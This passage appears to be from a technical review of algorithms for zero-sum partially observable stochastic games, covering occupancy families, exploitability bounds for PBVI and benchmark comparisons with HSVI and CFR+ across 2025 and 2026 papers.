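To choose strategies, the 2026 paper therefore uses a separate object, the private occupancy family. This family extends the 2025 paper's occupancy sets to the intermediate states. An occupancy set holds every occupancy state consistent with a player's own past rules. At each step, only the acting player's family changes. Choosing rules against the whole family keeps the reduction lossless, meaning it preserves payoffs, equilibria and what each player knows.

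Whole families are too large to handle directly. In 2025, Escudie and colleagues instead followed a single worst-case path through the occupancy states. At each stage, they used one linear program to find player 1's rule and its dual to find the opponent's response. If such a path passes through a state where several rules tie as optimal, the safety of the strategy depends on which one the solver picks.

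The 2025 paper also bounds exploitability in terms of $\delta$, the largest distance from any reachable conditional distribution to the nearest sampled one. Without discounting, the bound for $H$ stages works out to $2m\delta H(H+1)$, where $m$ is the largest absolute reward. For ten-stage pennies this is $440\,\delta$, so $\delta$ would have to be about 0.0001 to guarantee an exploitability of at most 0.05. Measured exploitability is more useful evidence than this bound, which also fails for a strategy that breaks ties arbitrarily, as the mirrored game shows.

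### Benchmarks in 2025

The 2025 paper tested three variants of PBVI against HSVI and CFR+, with a two-hour limit. The games included two tiger games with noisy listening, two robots competing to clean a room (recycling), two transmitters sharing a channel (MABC), repeated pennies, and pursuit on a small grid.

HSVI finished the pennies game up to five stages but ran out of time on every other game with four or more stages. CFR+ ran out of memory on four-stage competitive tiger and seven-stage adversarial tiger. At least one PBVI variant returned a strategy with exploitability of 0.04 or less on every game of up to seven stages except four-stage pursuit, and the most heavily pruned variant was the most reliable.

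The pursuit games were harder, with rewards between −100 and 0. On the three versions with four stages, the most heavily pruned PBVI variant had exploitabilities of 1, 6 and 0, while another variant reached 95 on one of them. Neither baseline finished any of these four-stage games. On one three-stage version, CFR+ had an exploitability of 0.10, lower than the 0.92 and 3.86 of two PBVI variants.

CFR+ also did well on pennies, where each player has few histories. The tests measured the exploitability of player 1's strategy, which was 0.06 for CFR+ at ten stages. Calculating it for the PBVI variants exceeded the budget, so the comparison is incomplete. In Delage and colleagues' version of pennies, player 1 hides the coins and has a unique optimal probability for each, so the benchmark does not test the ties that make player 2's guess unsafe.

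### Benchmarks in 2026

The 2026 paper compared the two-step method with the single-program version of PBVI, HSVI and a basic implementation of CFR+. The table shows some of its results, with time in seconds followed by exploitability.

| Game and stages | Two-step PBVI | Single-program PBVI | CFR+ | HSVI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial tiger, 5 | 30; 0.00 | 51; 0.00 | 181; 0.01 | out of time |
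| Adversarial tiger, 10 | 287; 0.02 | 7,648; 0.05 | out of memory | out of time |
| MABC, 4 | 15; 0.00 | 312; 0.01 | 4; 0.00 | out of time |
| MABC, 10 | 1,377; 0.05 | out of time | out of memory | out of time |
| Recycling, 3 | 27; 0.00 | 5; 0.00 | 6; 0.00 | 430; 0.00 |
| Recycling, 10 | 1,616; 0.00 | 23,798; 0.05 | out of memory | out of time |
| Competitive tiger, 3 | 48; 0.02 | 45; 0.02 | 17; 0.00 | 291; 0.00 |
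| Competitive tiger, 7 | 450; 0.08 | 1,685; 0.06 | out of memory | out of time |

The two-step method clearly does better in the longer games. On adversarial tiger, it was about 27 times as fast as the single program at ten stages and reached an exploitability of 0.02 at 12 stages. At 14 stages the exploitability rose to 0.18, in a game with a value of about −2.9. Its exploitability of 0.05 on ten-stage MABC is large relative to that game's value of about 0.17.

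The baselines often do better on short games. CFR+ was faster on three- and four-stage MABC and on Kuhn's simplified poker game, which it solved in 0.01 seconds against 0.2. On three-stage competitive tiger, both CFR+ and HSVI found less exploitable strategies than either version of PBVI. The paper states that the two-step method was never more exploitable than the single program at the longest horizons reported, but its own results for competitive tiger with four, five and seven stages contradict this.

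The 2025 and 2026 comparisons both omit the sequence-form linear program, which solved six-stage pennies in at most two seconds in Delage and colleagues' tests. The results therefore show that PBVI scales better than two baselines, but not that it beats every method that works on the whole game.

### Later work in 2026

In October 2026, Escudie and colleagues replaced the stored value function with one current strategy for each player. Their conservative policy iteration improves both strategies along the occupancy states that these strategies produce. Each update uses a single linear function, the payoff of the current pair of strategies, instead of a collection of envelopes. Continued exploration directs the computation to states where the current strategies are exploitable. They report that the method is competitive with PBVI, HSVI and CFR+ on short games and often achieves a better trade-off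 between running time and exploitability on longer ones.

In *Scalable Solutions to Zero-Sum Partially Observable Stochastic Games Through Belief Aggregation*, Hammar and Alpcan group beliefs and give guarantees on the approximation. Their method applies to one-sided games, a simpler information structure where a belief about the hidden state can replace the occupancy state.
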